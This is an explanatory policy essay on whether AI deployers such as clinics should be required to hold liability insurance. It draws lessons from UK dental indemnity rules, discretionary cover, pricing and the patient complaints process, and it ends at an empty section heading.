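# Compulsory liability insurance for AI deployers, and what the dental indemnity rule can teach

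## What would a duty to insure ask of AI deployers?

Compulsory liability insurance is a legal duty to hold a policy that compensates people the policyholder harms. Almost every country imposes it on motorists, and the UK applies a similar rule to dentists, who may not practise without insurance or indemnity that can compensate an injured patient. Since about 2019, European expert groups and lawmakers have discussed extending this duty to high-risk AI systems, those whose errors can seriously harm health, safety or rights, as in medicine, hiring or lending. In one version, the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, would have to insure, while the developer that built the system could choose whether to. This duty is attractive because an insurer with its own money at stake might charge careless deployers more and examine their systems closely before agreeing to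 cover them.

### From a missed tumour to an insurer's payment

A hypothetical case in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), from Medical Protection, a members' organisation that defends doctors and dentists against claims, shows where such a policy would apply. A 64-year-old man with a three-month cough has a chest X-ray. An AI system screens the image first and flags nothing. Reassured, the consultant radiologist notes only a prominent shadow at the root of the right lung and attributes it to the aorta. The GP treats the man for reflux. Six months later, new scans show lung cancer that has spread to the bones, and he dies within months. A review of the first X-ray finds an abnormality that should have prompted further investigation.

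Suppose a private clinic took the X-ray and licensed the AI system from a software company. The software company is the developer, the clinic is the deployer, and the injured person is the patient, who chose neither the system nor its supplier. His family's lawyers write to the clinic, which passes the letter to its liability insurer. The insurer investigates, decides whether to fight or settle, and pays the damages the clinic legally owes. It may then try to recover some of the money from the developer, either under a clause in which the developer promised to reimburse the clinic or through a statutory claim for contribution.

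All of this depends on the clinic being liable. Very few AI cases have reached the English courts, so the best guide is a legal statement published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under a senior judge. The statement is non-binding, as the law firm Pinsent Masons points out. The taskforce reasons that a hospital that buys in a diagnostic tool cannot defend a patient's claim by blaming the tool's maker, because diagnosis is part of the care the hospital undertook to provide. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives this example for an NHS trust, but a private clinic that took on the diagnosis would probably be in much the same position. A claim against the treating organisation is also "far more likely" than one against the developer, according to NHS Resolution's *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues*, written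 for the NHS bodies whose negligence claims it handles.

The family must still prove negligence and show that it affected the outcome. The hardest situation in Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) is when a clinician reasonably relied on an AI that was wrong. The defence will argue that nobody at the clinic was careless. If the court agrees, the claim fails and the family gets nothing from the clinic's policy, however generous its terms, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. In the X-ray case the abnormality was visible, which helps the family. They would be in a much weaker position with a tumour that no competent radiologist could have spotted.

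They could turn to the developer instead, but the clinic's insurance would not pay a claim that succeeds only against the developer. The taskforce suggests that a developer may owe a duty of care if it knew, or should have known, that its system was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to detect. Product liability, which requires a defect but no proof of fault, is less promising in Great Britain. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 mainly covers tangible goods, so a scanner with AI built in might count as a product, while stand-alone software probably does not. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive includes software, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. Medical Protection expects it to apply in Northern Ireland from that date too, so which company a patient could claim against may depend on whether the tumour was missed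 in Belfast or Birmingham.

Medical Protection wants Britain to follow the EU, and it has an interest in this because its members are the obvious people to sue when developers are out of reach. But its complaint about uncertainty is widely shared. Members of the UK's National AI Commission, which advised on regulating AI in healthcare, agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption. Their September 2026 report acknowledged that clinicians might take the blame for faulty systems, though Medical Protection complained that it made no specific recommendation on product liability. In the EU, the withdrawal of a proposed AI Liability Directive left gaps that the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses with Jahangir in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026). By late October, lawmakers had split over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist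 allies clash over AI liability rules*).

A duty to insure would not settle any of this. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, argue that insurance for AI companies in general stops reflecting risk, even if it is compulsory, when gaps in the law, statutory safe harbours or weak enforcement let the companies escape paying for the harm they do. The fair price of covering claims that nobody can win is close to zero, however much the system harms patients.

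### What the policy pays, and when

*Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance* (Faure and Li, 2022) explains that, in the simplest case, the premium, or price of a policy, equals the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. A clinic with a 1 in 100 chance each year of a £500,000 claim would pay £5,000 a year, plus something for the insurer's costs and profit. An insurer that knows little about the probability or size of a clinic's losses will add a further margin for the uncertainty, or decline the business.

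The limit is the most the insurer will pay, and the excess is the first part of a claim, which the clinic pays itself. Suppose a clinic faces an award of £600,000, and its policy has an excess of £10,000 and a limit of £500,000 above that. The clinic pays the first £10,000, the insurer pays the next £500,000, and the clinic owes the remaining £90,000. If the clinic doesn't have £90,000, the family won't receive the full award.

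A clinic whose policy excluded claims arising from AI would still have liability insurance, but the insurer would pay nothing for the missed tumour. A duty to insure would therefore have to explicitly require cover for AI losses. Clyde & Co also warn of "silent AI" exposure, where a policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes harm from AI-assisted decisions, and the parties find out whether it is covered only after someone sues.

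Policies also differ in what triggers them. An occurrence policy covers harm that happened while it was in force, even if the claim arrives years later, whereas a claims-made policy covers claims that arrive while it is in force, usually including claims about past work. Suppose the clinic misses the tumour in 2027 and closes in 2029, and the family sues in 2030. With occurrence cover, the 2027 insurer pays. With claims-made cover, the 2027 policy does not pay, and there is no policy in 2030 unless the clinic bought run-off cover, which covers claims made after a policy or practice has ended. The difference matters for diagnostic AI because, as NHS Resolution notes, harm may take several years to become apparent. A regulator who checks a clinic's certificate on the day the system goes live therefore learns little about whether a claim made years later will be covered.

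Insurance can also create moral hazard, which means that people take less care when someone else will pay for the loss. A fully insured clinic, for example, has less reason to hire a second radiologist to check the AI. Insurers also face adverse selection, which means that the riskiest clinics tend to be the keenest buyers when the insurer cannot tell them apart from safer ones, so its customers are riskier than it priced for. Compulsory cover stops safer clinics from opting out, but the riskiest can still seek out whichever insurer asks the fewest questions. A clinic is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. A clinic with £50,000 in assets can lose only £50,000, so a possible £600,000 judgment gives it no more financial reason to be careful than a £50,000 one.

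### No cover, no deployment

Under the proposal, an organisation would need liability insurance to put a high-risk AI system into use and to keep it in use. The insurance would have to cover the organisation's legal liability to people harmed by that use, up to at least a set minimum amount.

The European Parliament came close to this in a 2020 resolution, which called for strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for operators of high-risk AI systems, and for compulsory insurance to cover it. Faure and Li raise two objections that apply equally to a duty on deployers. First, they argue that "high-risk" is the wrong trigger. The main economic reason for compelling anyone to insure is that they may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and a system can be high-risk without threatening anyone's solvency. Recruitment software, for example, threatens applicants' dignity and rights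 but is unlikely to bankrupt an employer. Second, they worry that insurers would become "de facto licensors", because any use that no insurer would cover would have to stop, whether or not it was worthwhile.

The solvency objection is strong if the purpose is to get victims paid. It also limits how much the duty could change incentives, because a wealthy hospital group that must pay every claim itself already bears the full cost of its liability. An insurer could offer such a deployer mostly expertise, and perhaps a second opinion on the system.

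One argument for putting the duty on the deployer comes from Faure and Li, who would attach it only to the party that controls the activity, because requiring everyone in the supply chain to insure would add to costs. Motor insurance works this way. The victim claims directly against the vehicle's insurer, which pays and then pursues anyone else at fault, including a software supplier. The bereaved family in the X-ray case would likewise have a single insurer to claim against. Medical Protection counters that responsibility belongs further up the chain, because clinicians have little control over how an AI system is designed or how it behaves after an update. Both positions are partly right, because a clinic decides which tool to buy, what to use it for and who checks the output, but it cannot retrain the model. According to the taskforce's analysis, courts are more likely to hold the developer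 liable the more a system does without human input. If systems become more autonomous, a policy covering only the deployer would therefore cover a shrinking share of the harm.

### Compensation, price and proof

Supporters of compulsory cover want it to compensate injured people, make dangerous uses of AI cost more than safe ones, and produce evidence, which outsiders can check, that a system is acceptably safe for its stated use. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which proposes a certification scheme for AI, relies on insurance for all three. Insurers would price the risk, turn away uncertified systems and require certificates to be withdrawn after an incident. The paper assumes that insurers already act as private regulators in medicine, aviation and heavy industry. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a more mixed record, even though Trout works for a company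 that underwrites AI risk and might be expected to take a rosier view. Some insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win market share or encouraged customers to comply only superficially.

Compensation is the easiest of the aims to test because people with valid claims either receive what they are owed or do not. The test includes claims against deployers that have closed or gone bankrupt.

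For risk to be "priced in", the premium has to move when the danger moves. An insurer's expected yearly payout for the clinic is

*N × h × c × s*,

where *N* is the number of scans, *h* the chance that a scan leads to a harmful miss, *c* the share of those harms that end in a payment, and *s* the average payment. With invented figures of 20,000 scans, one harmful miss in 20,000, one payment for every ten harms and £300,000 a payment, the expected payout is £30,000 a year. If the clinic switches to a system that halves the harmful misses, the figure falls to £15,000, and a risk-based premium should fall by about as much. A premium set only by the clinic's turnover would not move at all. So the test is to take two deployers of the same size, with similar patients but different error rates, and compare their quotes. The safer one should pay less, by something like the difference in expected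 losses, and should know this before it chooses a system. Insurers cannot do that without a way of getting from what they can observe to what they will pay. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a study of autonomous AI agents, treats this as the missing layer in most proposals for AI insurance: someone has to map the system's observable behaviour, the setting and the customer's exposure onto losses.

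The factor *c* limits how much of the damage a premium can reflect. In the example, the insurer pays nothing for nine harms in ten, so even a perfectly calculated premium reflects only a tenth of the damage.

"Verifiable" should have a stricter meaning than it usually does. An insurance certificate shows that a contract exists, with certain dates and a certain limit. Insurance makes the safety of the clinic's system verifiable only if a patient group, a regulator or another hospital can find out which version the insurer examined, on what kind of patients and for what task, and how it performed against a stated standard. The insurer must also have been prepared to refuse cover if the results were bad enough, because acceptance by an insurer that accepts every applicant is no evidence of safety. The evidence would need renewing when the developer changes the model, since a test of last year's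 version is weak evidence about the one now reading scans.

Cover can compensate patients without doing either of the other things. NHS Resolution tells hospitals that its indemnity still applies when staff use AI in unapproved ways, as long as they are treating NHS patients in the course of their employment. This protects patients, but it also means that a tool can be covered without anyone having vetted it. Compensation doesn't require an insurer either. BP had no insurance for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and paid enormous sums from its own resources, and Faure and Li would let deployers satisfy a duty with bank guarantees, bonds or reserves. A bank that guarantees a clinic's debts will check its accounts, but has much less reason to check how often the clinic's software misses a tumour.

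The aims can also conflict. One tool Trout lists for controlling moral hazard is refusing to pay when the customer has broken the policy's terms. If the clinic promised that a radiologist would check every scan and then let the AI work alone, a refusal would punish the clinic but leave the family with nothing. Motor insurance avoids this by barring the insurer from raising such defences against the victim. A law for AI could do the same and let the insurer reclaim the money from the clinic afterwards, but the insurer would recover nothing from a judgment-proof clinic.

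## How does a dentist's registration depend on indemnity?

UK dentists must already have indemnity cover. The General Dental Council, which regulates the profession, can remove from its register anyone who practises without it. But the council usually takes dentists' word that they have cover, and the law accepts a form of cover that gives neither the dentist nor the patient a right to payment.

### Who must have cover, and for what

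A state scheme pays negligence claims against NHS hospital staff in England. High-street dentists have no such scheme, even for their NHS patients. They work as private contractors and, according to the National Audit Office's *Costs of clinical negligence* (2025), are generally liable for claims against them. In IFF Research's *Clinical Indemnity* (2023), a survey for the Department of Health and Social Care, 98% of dental professionals who did NHS work said they had private insurance or discretionary indemnity for it.

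Section 26A of the *Dentists Act 1984* requires a practising dentist to have an "indemnity arrangement" in force that provides "appropriate cover". The arrangement can be an insurance policy, another arrangement for indemnifying a person, or a combination of the two. Cover is appropriate if it suits "the nature and extent of the risks" of practising. Section 36L uses the same wording for dental care professionals, such as dental nurses, hygienists and technicians, but applies it to each title separately, so someone registered as both a hygienist and a therapist needs cover for both roles. People who aren't working, or whose jobs are entirely non-clinical, generally need none.

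Parliament set no minimum sum and listed no procedures. The council's professional standards don't define "appropriate" either, according to *The difference between occurrence-based and claims-made indemnity* by D'Cruz, who runs the British Dental Association's indemnity scheme. A dentist who places implants needs more cover than one who only does check-ups, but has to work out how much more.

The 2005 version of section 26A of the *Dentists Act 1984* required dentists to supply evidence of "adequate and appropriate insurance" when they renewed their registration. The present wording dates from 2014, when the government imposed a similar duty on every regulated health profession. A review led by Finlay Scott had recommended this, and an EU directive on cross-border healthcare committed the UK to legislate. The Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum to the General Dental Council (Indemnity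 Arrangements)* (2015) gives the purpose as redress for people harmed by negligent care. Nothing in it suggests that ministers expected the duty to make dentists safer.

### Joining, renewing and returning

By law, applicants to the register must supply documents showing that they have cover or will have it by the time they start work. If these look incomplete, the *General Dental Council (Indemnity Arrangements) (Dentists and Dental Care Professionals) Rules 2015* let the registrar ask for more. The applicant might then send a copy of the policy with its number and expiry date, or written confirmation that an employer's cover will apply or that cover will be in place in time. The applicant has 28 days to reply, which the council extended from a proposed 14 after a consultation. In practice, new registrants sign a declaration on the application form, according to Dental Protection (2016),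 the dental arm of Medical Protection.

Dentists renew their registration every year in November and December, and dental care professionals in June and July. At renewal, the General Dental Council seems to ask for less than the rules require. Rule 5 says that before the new registration period starts, the dentist must provide the registrar with "documents conferring, or evidencing" appropriate cover. The council's *Indemnity guidance* mentions only a declaration that the dentist has cover, or will have it before starting work. Dental Protection tells its members that the council does not require them to show the evidence at renewal.

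The council most likely treats the declaration itself as the document. The rules accept "written confirmation" of cover from people joining or returning, which supports this reading, although rule 5 doesn't use the phrase. So a dentist renewing this December makes a declaration, and produces a policy or membership certificate only if the council asks.

The 2015 rules are stricter for dentists returning to the register after a career break, a missed fee, or removal for breaking the indemnity rules. They must send, without being asked, a copy of the policy or written confirmation of their own or an employer's cover. But the rules do not say who must write the confirmation, and the council's website again describes a declaration. The other paperwork is more extensive, and the Dental Defence Union's *Maintaining your GDC registration* lists a character reference, a health and self-declaration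 form, a training record and evidence of English.

Indemnity also depends on registration. The British Dental Association warned that dentists who missed the fee deadline on 31 December 2025 would have to stop work the next day, and that their indemnity would cease when they left the register. The official time for rejoining is about 15 working days, though it sometimes takes longer. According to the Dental Defence Union, the council sends indemnity providers a list of people it has removed for non-payment. The council learns of lapsed cover less reliably, because Rule 6 requires dentists to notify the registrar if their cover ends but puts no such duty on insurers or defence organisations.

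A false declaration may lead to a fitness to practise investigation, in which the council considers whether a dentist should stay on the register. Practising without appropriate cover is a breach whatever the dentist declared. The registrar can remove the dentist from the register, or treat the breach as misconduct and refer it to the council's Investigating Committee. A dentist removed this way can return after satisfying the registrar that they have cover and meet the other conditions.

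The General Dental Council can impose these serious penalties only after it discovers a breach. Its earlier *Guidance on indemnity*, in force from 2016, told professionals that they would have to prove their cover if the council asked, a patient claimed, or someone complained about their fitness to practise. Claims and complaints come after something has gone wrong, but an employer may check sooner. The Dental Defence Union's *Do GDC registered dental professionals still need their own indemnity?* (2021) advises practices to obtain and keep a valid certificate for each dental professional who works there.

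### What counts as cover

The council recognises insurance, membership of a dental defence organisation, and NHS indemnity. An employer can provide the insurance or the membership, but the dentist is still responsible for checking that the cover is enough.

| Form of cover | Who pays the patient | How the patient could go unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance policy | An insurer, under a contract and usually up to a limit | An exclusion applies, the award exceeds the limit, or the claim arrives after a claims-made policy has ended |
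| Defence organisation membership | The organisation, if it agrees to help | The organisation declines |
| Employer's cover | The employer's insurer or defence organisation | The cover omits some of the dentist's tasks, hours or workplaces |
| NHS indemnity | A state scheme, for certain NHS work such as hospital dentistry | The harm occurred in private or high-street work outside the scheme |

Cover from an employer or the NHS usually pays for patients' claims but not for the dentist's defence in a council investigation, as Dental Protection's *Protect and survive* (2024) points out. This gap is a selling point for Dental Protection's own membership, and it matters more to dentists than to patients.

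Discretionary indemnity is the most common form of cover in dentistry. Of the 309 dental professionals in IFF Research's survey, 56% said they had it, 29% said they had insurance, and 15% didn't know. Some respondents named a provider that does not offer the type of cover they said they had. When the researchers instead classified respondents by the provider they named, 58% used discretionary providers and 26% used insurers.

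An insurer has a contractual duty to pay claims that fall within the policy, whereas a discretionary provider promises only to consider helping. *Appropriate clinical negligence cover* (2022), a summary of consultation responses, describes the government's other concerns. Discretionary providers have no legal obligation to hold enough reserves to meet claims, they need not disclose their full financial position, and the financial regulators that supervise insurers do not supervise them.

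Defence organisations reply that discretion works in members' favour. Dental Protection sets no cap on its help to individual UK dental members and says it has never refused a member help purely because of cost. Its largest settlement for a UK member up to the end of 2018 was more than £812,000. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that discretion can also help a dentist whose claim an insurer would have excluded. The government knew of only a limited number of refusals by defence organisations, and insurers refuse claims too. Among health professionals of all kinds who had faced a claim, 6% told IFF Research that a provider had refused to cover one, for reasons such as late notification or work outside the agreed cover.

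The defence organisations have disagreed about discretionary indemnity. According to a 2006 High Court judgment published by the National Archives, the Medical Defence Union thought it less satisfactory than an insurance contract, so it gave its members both. Dental Protection took the opposite view. The judge wrote that discretionary indemnity "gives rise to concern on a broad front".

Clive Worthington, a retired wood machinist from Essex, had dental implants in 2008. They failed, and several further operations left him in agony. Vince (2025), the MP for Harlow, where Worthington had lived, told the House of Commons in *Dentists (Indemnity Arrangements)* that a county court had awarded him £117,378 in damages and legal costs in November 2019. The dentist's only cover was membership of the Dental Defence Union, which used its discretion not to help, and Worthington received nothing. He took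 his own life in 2022. The union would not comment on the case but described such refusals as very rare, according to *Man takes life after failing to receive compensation for dental treatment*.

The dentist had a recognised form of indemnity, yet the patient went unpaid. It's unclear whether insurance would have paid him, because the dentist, though on the UK register, reportedly did the work in Hungary, and an insurer might have excluded treatment abroad. But the dentist or the council could at least have read a written exclusion before the treatment began.

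### A voluntary code instead of a new law

Ministers had considered ending discretionary cover before the court made that award. The consultation, which opened in December 2018, offered a choice between keeping the existing arrangements and requiring professionals outside the state schemes to hold cover supervised by the financial regulators. The government preferred supervision, as did most of the respondents who answered the question. Insurance associations and law firms were among the strongest supporters. Some dentists and defence organisations saw no evidence that change was needed. Others worried that Insurance Premium Tax and extra administration would raise the cost of private treatment.

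In 2020 a public inquiry into the surgeon Ian Paterson strengthened the case for change. Some of his private patients had struggled to get compensation, while NHS patients had received it through the state scheme. The inquiry called for urgent reform of indemnity products and a national safety net. Four years later Caulfield (2024), then a health minister, accepted the defence organisations' proposal to write their own code of practice. The organisations launched the code on 6 January 2025, and that July Dalton (2025), also a health minister, announced an independent evaluation of how they had implemented it.

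The code covers decision-making, independent review of complaints and an attestation about each organisation's finances. Caulfield said professionals would also learn the basis for any decision to decline a claim. A dentist whose organisation refuses to help can now ask for an independent review, but the patient still has no right to an indemnity payment. Ministers were still considering further reforms in mid-2025, including cover for criminal acts.

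Vince proposed a simpler remedy, a bill to amend section 26A so that only an insurance policy would count as indemnity. Dexter noted in *No protection* that its second reading had slipped to 12 September 2025, when the Commons was not expected to sit. In May 2026, UK Parliament's *Dentists (Indemnity Arrangements) Bill* page still listed it as a bill, not an Act.

Australia already requires insurance. According to Dental Protection, the Dental Board of Australia defines an acceptable arrangement as one that secures insurance against civil liability for negligence. The board's registration standard gives dentists who lose cover seven days to notify it, whereas UK dentists must report the loss "as soon as is reasonably practicable". Practising without cover is not an offence in Australia, but it can lead to action over the dentist's conduct. Insurers of health professionals must generally register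 with the national prudential regulator, which supervises their finances. Australian patients are therefore less exposed to a provider that simply decides not to pay, though a policy can still have limits and exclusions.

### Old claims and new guidance

Worthington's award came 11 years after his treatment. When claims take this long, the choice between occurrence and claims-made cover matters a great deal. Nearly two-thirds of dental professionals told IFF Research they had occurrence cover, and 23% had claims-made cover. Another 10% mentioned claims-paid cover, a narrower kind under which the claim must be made, reported and settled before the policy ends.

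Claims-made insurance can look cheaper, but a dentist who changes provider will probably need extra cover for past work, as the British Dental Association's *GDC revised guidance on indemnity and insurance* explains. A dentist who retires has the same problem, and in its 2016 guidance the council told people with insurance to arrange run-off cover. The annual declaration is poorly suited to enforcing this, because dentists who have retired and left the register no longer renew their registration, which is when the council could ask about old patients. Dental Protection avoids the gap by letting former members request help with incidents from their time as members, but that help is discretionary.

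*Appropriate clinical negligence cover* reports that 63% of those who answered the question in the government's consultation thought ministers should specify the type of cover by law. Occurrence cover was preferred by 21%, and claims-made cover with run-off built in on death or retirement by 22%. Most also favoured a minimum standard, such as a minimum amount for each claim.

The General Dental Council consulted on its guidance in 2023 and chose to explain the existing duty more clearly. The revised version, in force since 12 February 2024, adds no new requirements, according to its *GDC publishes outcome report on its consultation* (2023). It gives dental professionals a checklist of questions about a product, such as whether it covers all their tasks, workplaces and hours, what its financial limits are, and whether a patient could still receive compensation if they claimed after the cover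 had expired.

In its *Response to General Dental Council consultation on guidance on professional indemnity* (2023), the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the health regulators, called the draft guidance an improvement but neither agreed nor disagreed that it explained the duty clearly. The Authority wanted a plainer account of how discretionary indemnity differs from insurance and of when a provider might refuse to pay, for example after a criminal conviction, work outside the dentist's scope of practice, or a failure to cooperate. It also asked whether the council had taken legal advice on how far it could interpret "appropriate". The final guidance explains the types of cover, but the council cannot insist on insurance while the Act allows other arrangements, so it relies heavily on dentists to ask the right questions about their cover. In IFF Research's survey, 70% of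 dental professionals did not know the limitations of their cover.

### What dentists pay

Dental professionals in the same survey paid an average of £4,036 a year for their cover, about half the average for doctors. The median was £4,000, and only 3% paid more than £10,000.

Providers base these prices partly on the type and amount of work a dentist does. Dental Protection tailors membership to working hours, types of work and locations. Owners of up to three unincorporated practices get protection against claims over other people's work as standard, while those with more must apply for it separately. Members who place implants or perform sinus lifts, which build up bone in the upper jaw, need a grade of membership that includes those procedures. Dental Protection warns that it is unlikely to be able to help members who are in the wrong grade, and that they may also have broken the council's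 rules.

The dentist's record also matters, though the evidence is thinner. On an application form, the British Dental Association (2019) asks dentists about their specialties and previous cover, and whether any provider has refused, cancelled or declined to renew their cover. The association also requires applicants to belong to one of its higher membership tiers, which come with advice and, for practice owners, template policies. In *Why choose our cover?*, the association says that access to this help before things go wrong lowers the risk and is reflected in the price, but it gives no figures. Some professionals told IFF Research that they had negotiated lower premiums after arguing that the provider had misjudged their risk.

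These questions measure some parts of an expected payout better than others. Hours roughly indicate how many treatments a dentist gives, and procedures help predict how often harm occurs and how much it costs. Skill is much harder to measure, so two dentists who work the same hours and place the same number of implants would probably get similar quotes unless one had a worse record. Even the record is an imprecise measure of skill, since half of the dental professionals in the survey had faced at least one claim. The providers do not publish how much a past claim adds to the price.

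### What the council learns from the check

A dentist whom no provider will cover cannot lawfully practise, so a provider's decision can still end a career. An ophthalmologist complained to IFF Research that "the insurance company decides who can and cannot work as a doctor." Faure and Li feared that insurers would take on this role of "de facto licensor" with AI. But a refusal might reflect poor treatment, an unusual mix of procedures or a provider leaving that part of the market. The council's routine check doesn't cover the reason for a refusal or what an insurer examined before accepting someone.

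When a dentist renews their registration, the council learns that the dentist claims to have cover. If it then asks for the certificate, it can confirm that the cover exists and see who provides it. It can check the limits and exclusions if it also has the full terms, but it can't judge the dentist's clinical skill from any of this information.

The General Dental Council relies on other evidence to assess competence. In its *Application for UK dental care professionals* (2024), it asks for certified copies of qualifications and a character reference. People who have been off the register for more than five years must submit five years of training certificates, an activity log and a development plan, according to its *Restoring your name to the register*. The indemnity declaration adds nothing to this evidence, because careful and careless dentists can hold the same cover and truthfully declare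 it.

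## Who handles complaints, and who learns from them?

Dental patients in the UK go to one organisation for a refund, another for damages and a third to have a dangerous dentist stopped, so someone who wants all three may have to make the same complaint several times. The organisations refer some cases to one another, but none sees every complaint, and the dentist's indemnity provider often relies on the dentist to report complaints.

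### One failed root canal

Suppose a woman pays £900 for a private root canal and crown. The tooth becomes infected, she misses two weeks of work, and another dentist quotes £2,000 to redo the treatment. She must first complain to the practice. If that fails, she can turn to the Dental Complaints Service, which the General Dental Council funds to help settle complaints about private care.

She has 12 months to complain from the treatment, or from when she realised something was wrong, according to the Dental Complaints Service's *We can help resolve private dental complaints*. The service can help her negotiate an apology, a refund, free repair work or a contribution towards another dentist's bill. The contribution covers only the extra cost of the new treatment, up to the price of the old one. She could therefore get her £900 back plus £900 of the extra £1,100, which leaves her £200 short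 of the new dentist's quote. She would get nothing for the pain or the lost wages. The dentist could also refuse to pay anything, because the service cannot compel anyone.

*Complaints about private dentistry rise by 133% in one year* (2025) reports that the Dental Complaints Service resolved 985 cases in 2024, up from 465 in 2023. The General Dental Council thinks the likely cause of the rise is that more people are going private because they cannot find NHS care. The service blames most complaints on a mismatch between what patients expected and what dentists thought they had agreed, according to *Dental practice communication is key to preventing complaints, DCS report finds*.

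If she had been an NHS patient, the Dental Complaints Service could not have helped. In England, she would have complained to the practice or to the local NHS body that pays for its services. NHS practices must by law declare how many written complaints they receive, under the rules in NHS England's *Primary care written complaints guidance notes*. GP and dental practices together received 142,997 written complaints in 2024-25, and 30.3% were fully upheld, according to NHS England's *Data on Written Complaints in the NHS, 2024-25* (2025). Clinical treatment was the most common subject for dental practices, at 28.9% of complaints. The count leaves out spoken complaints that need no investigation, so a practice that settles problems at the reception desk will look better than one that asks patients to write in.

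Her next step would be the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman, which takes NHS complaints that patients and providers in England could not settle. Its *General Dental Practice* records 1,771 complaints in 2024-25, of which the Ombudsman accepted only 11 for detailed investigation. It fully upheld two and partly upheld six. In one case, the Ombudsman found that a patient spent more than a year in severe pain after a practice failed to arrange follow-up for faulty root canal work. The Ombudsman can recommend an apology, a payment or a change in practice, but cannot enforce its recommendations. Payments can be very small. The Public Services Ombudsman for Wales (2026) got a practice to apologise for ignoring a complaint about an ill-fitting denture and to offer £50.

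### Stopping the dentist

She might also worry about the dentist's other patients and report the case to the General Dental Council. The council cannot order a refund or compensation, according to its *How we investigate public protection issues or concerns*. *Disciplinary action*, a guide from AvMA, a charity for patients harmed by medical care, states that the council also cannot fine the dentist, force an apology or make the dentist hand over her records.

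The council first decides whether there is anything to investigate, usually within five working days. Because her complaint concerns one patient's clinical treatment, the council would then probably request her records and ask a clinical adviser to review them. It closes about 80% of such cases at this point. In the rest, and in more complex cases, it gathers further evidence and decides whether to send the allegations to case examiners, who can refer the dentist to a hearing. The committee at that hearing can reprimand the dentist, impose conditions such as supervision, suspend the dentist or remove them from the register, according to the law firm Stephensons' *Frequently asked questions*.

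In 2025 the General Dental Council received 1,766 concerns, 26% more than in 2024 (General Dental Council, 2026). Patients raised 45% of them. On average, 34 of every 100 cases reached case examiners and 15 reached a hearing. *GDC fitness to practise concerns rise 26%* reports that the council removed 18 professionals from the register, nine of them dentists. The register held 47,916 dentists at the end of the year, according to the council's 2025 annual report announcement, so there was about one concern for every 35 dentists and one removal for every 5,300.

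These figures are a poor guide to how often dentists harm patients. Most patients with a bad filling never contact the regulator, and 60% of the allegations awaiting a first hearing concerned conduct, which can include dishonesty or abuse as well as poor treatment. New concerns are also spread unevenly across ethnic groups. Asian or Asian British dentists made up 31% of the register but 36% of new concerns, while White dentists made up 46% of the register and 35% of new concerns. The gap might reflect prejudice among complainants, differences in where and how dentists work, or both.

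The process is also slow. In 2025, cases spent an average of 78 working weeks in assessment, another 36 before the case examiners' final decision and another 57 before a first hearing. At the average pace for each stage, a case would take 171 working weeks, or more than three years. The streamlined route for single-patient cases is much faster, and its assessment time has fallen from 30 weeks to 16. But in December 2025 the council again failed the timeliness standard of its overseer, the Professional Standards Authority (*The PSA publishes its review of the General Dental Council's performance*, 2025). The authority wrote to the Health Secretary about its concerns.

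The council can act faster when patients may be in danger. It referred 149 professionals to its Interim Orders Committee in 2025, and 70% of those referrals led to a restriction or suspension while the investigation continued. The first hearing took place an average of 19 working days after referral.

### Suing for damages

The woman could get compensation for her pain and lost wages only through a claim for damages. The dentist's indemnity provider would normally handle the claim, and a court could order payment if the two sides did not settle. She would have to prove negligence, which is harder than showing that the treatment failed, because a root canal can fail even when the dentist does everything right.

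She generally has three years to start a claim, counted from when she knew about the injury. If she waited for a council hearing so she could use its findings, the deadline could easily pass. Suing may also make it harder to get an explanation. Dentists have a duty to be candid with patients, but the Dental Complaints Service warns that they are unlikely to admit liability if an admission could help a claim against them.

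### Who tells whom

The dentist is the main link between the General Dental Council and the indemnity provider. When the council opens a case, it suggests that the dentist contact their indemnifier, according to its *Information for dental professionals facing a fitness to practise investigation*. Most dentists have good reason to do so, because they want help with their defence. But if the council decides not to open a case, it tells the person who complained and not the dentist. The council closed 19% of new concerns at initial assessment in 2025, and dentists who never knew of those concerns could not have told their indemnity providers about them.

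Even less information flows the other way. Dentists must tell the council about criminal proceedings and findings by other regulators, but they have no general duty to report a patient's complaint or a settled claim. So a dentist could settle several claims in a few years without the council noticing a pattern, unless a patient, colleague or employer reported the dentist.

The council can demand more from a dentist it is already worried about. One dentist gave the council undertakings, or formal promises, that ran for 18 months from March 2022 and included disclosing any complaint within seven days. A year later the dentist took out the wrong tooth, and the council alleged that the dentist had failed to disclose the resulting complaint. This promise would have been unnecessary if every dentist already had to report complaints.

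Some information reaches the council without the dentist's help. The Dental Complaints Service referred 59 cases to the council's fitness to practise team in 2024, equal to 6% of the cases it resolved. The General Dental Council's *Fitness to Practise Statistical Report 2024* shows that NHS bodies and employers also report dentists, and that the council passes a small share of its cases back to the NHS. Indemnity providers can look up restrictions on the public register. They can also find complaint counts for individual NHS practices in NHS England's *Data on Written Complaints in the NHS, 2025-26* (2026), though the counts don't show which dentist was involved or how badly the patient was hurt.

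One argument for keeping defence organisations separate from the regulator is that dentists who expected their organisation to pass everything on would be slower to ask for advice after a mistake, when early advice might prevent further harm. The drawback is that the regulator, which could stop a dangerous dentist, doesn't see the claims. The defence organisation does, but it can affect a dentist's registration only by refusing cover.

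Australia connects its complaint bodies more closely. In most states, a patient concerned about a dentist's conduct or competence notifies the Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency, which works with the Dental Board. New South Wales and Queensland route complaints through their own state bodies instead. The national law requires the boards and the state bodies that handle health complaints to tell each other about cases that concern them both, so a patient who chooses the wrong office is less likely to lose out. But the board cannot award compensation, and the duty to share doesn't extend to insurers, so a regulator can still miss a settled claim.

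### Where would someone harmed by AI complain?

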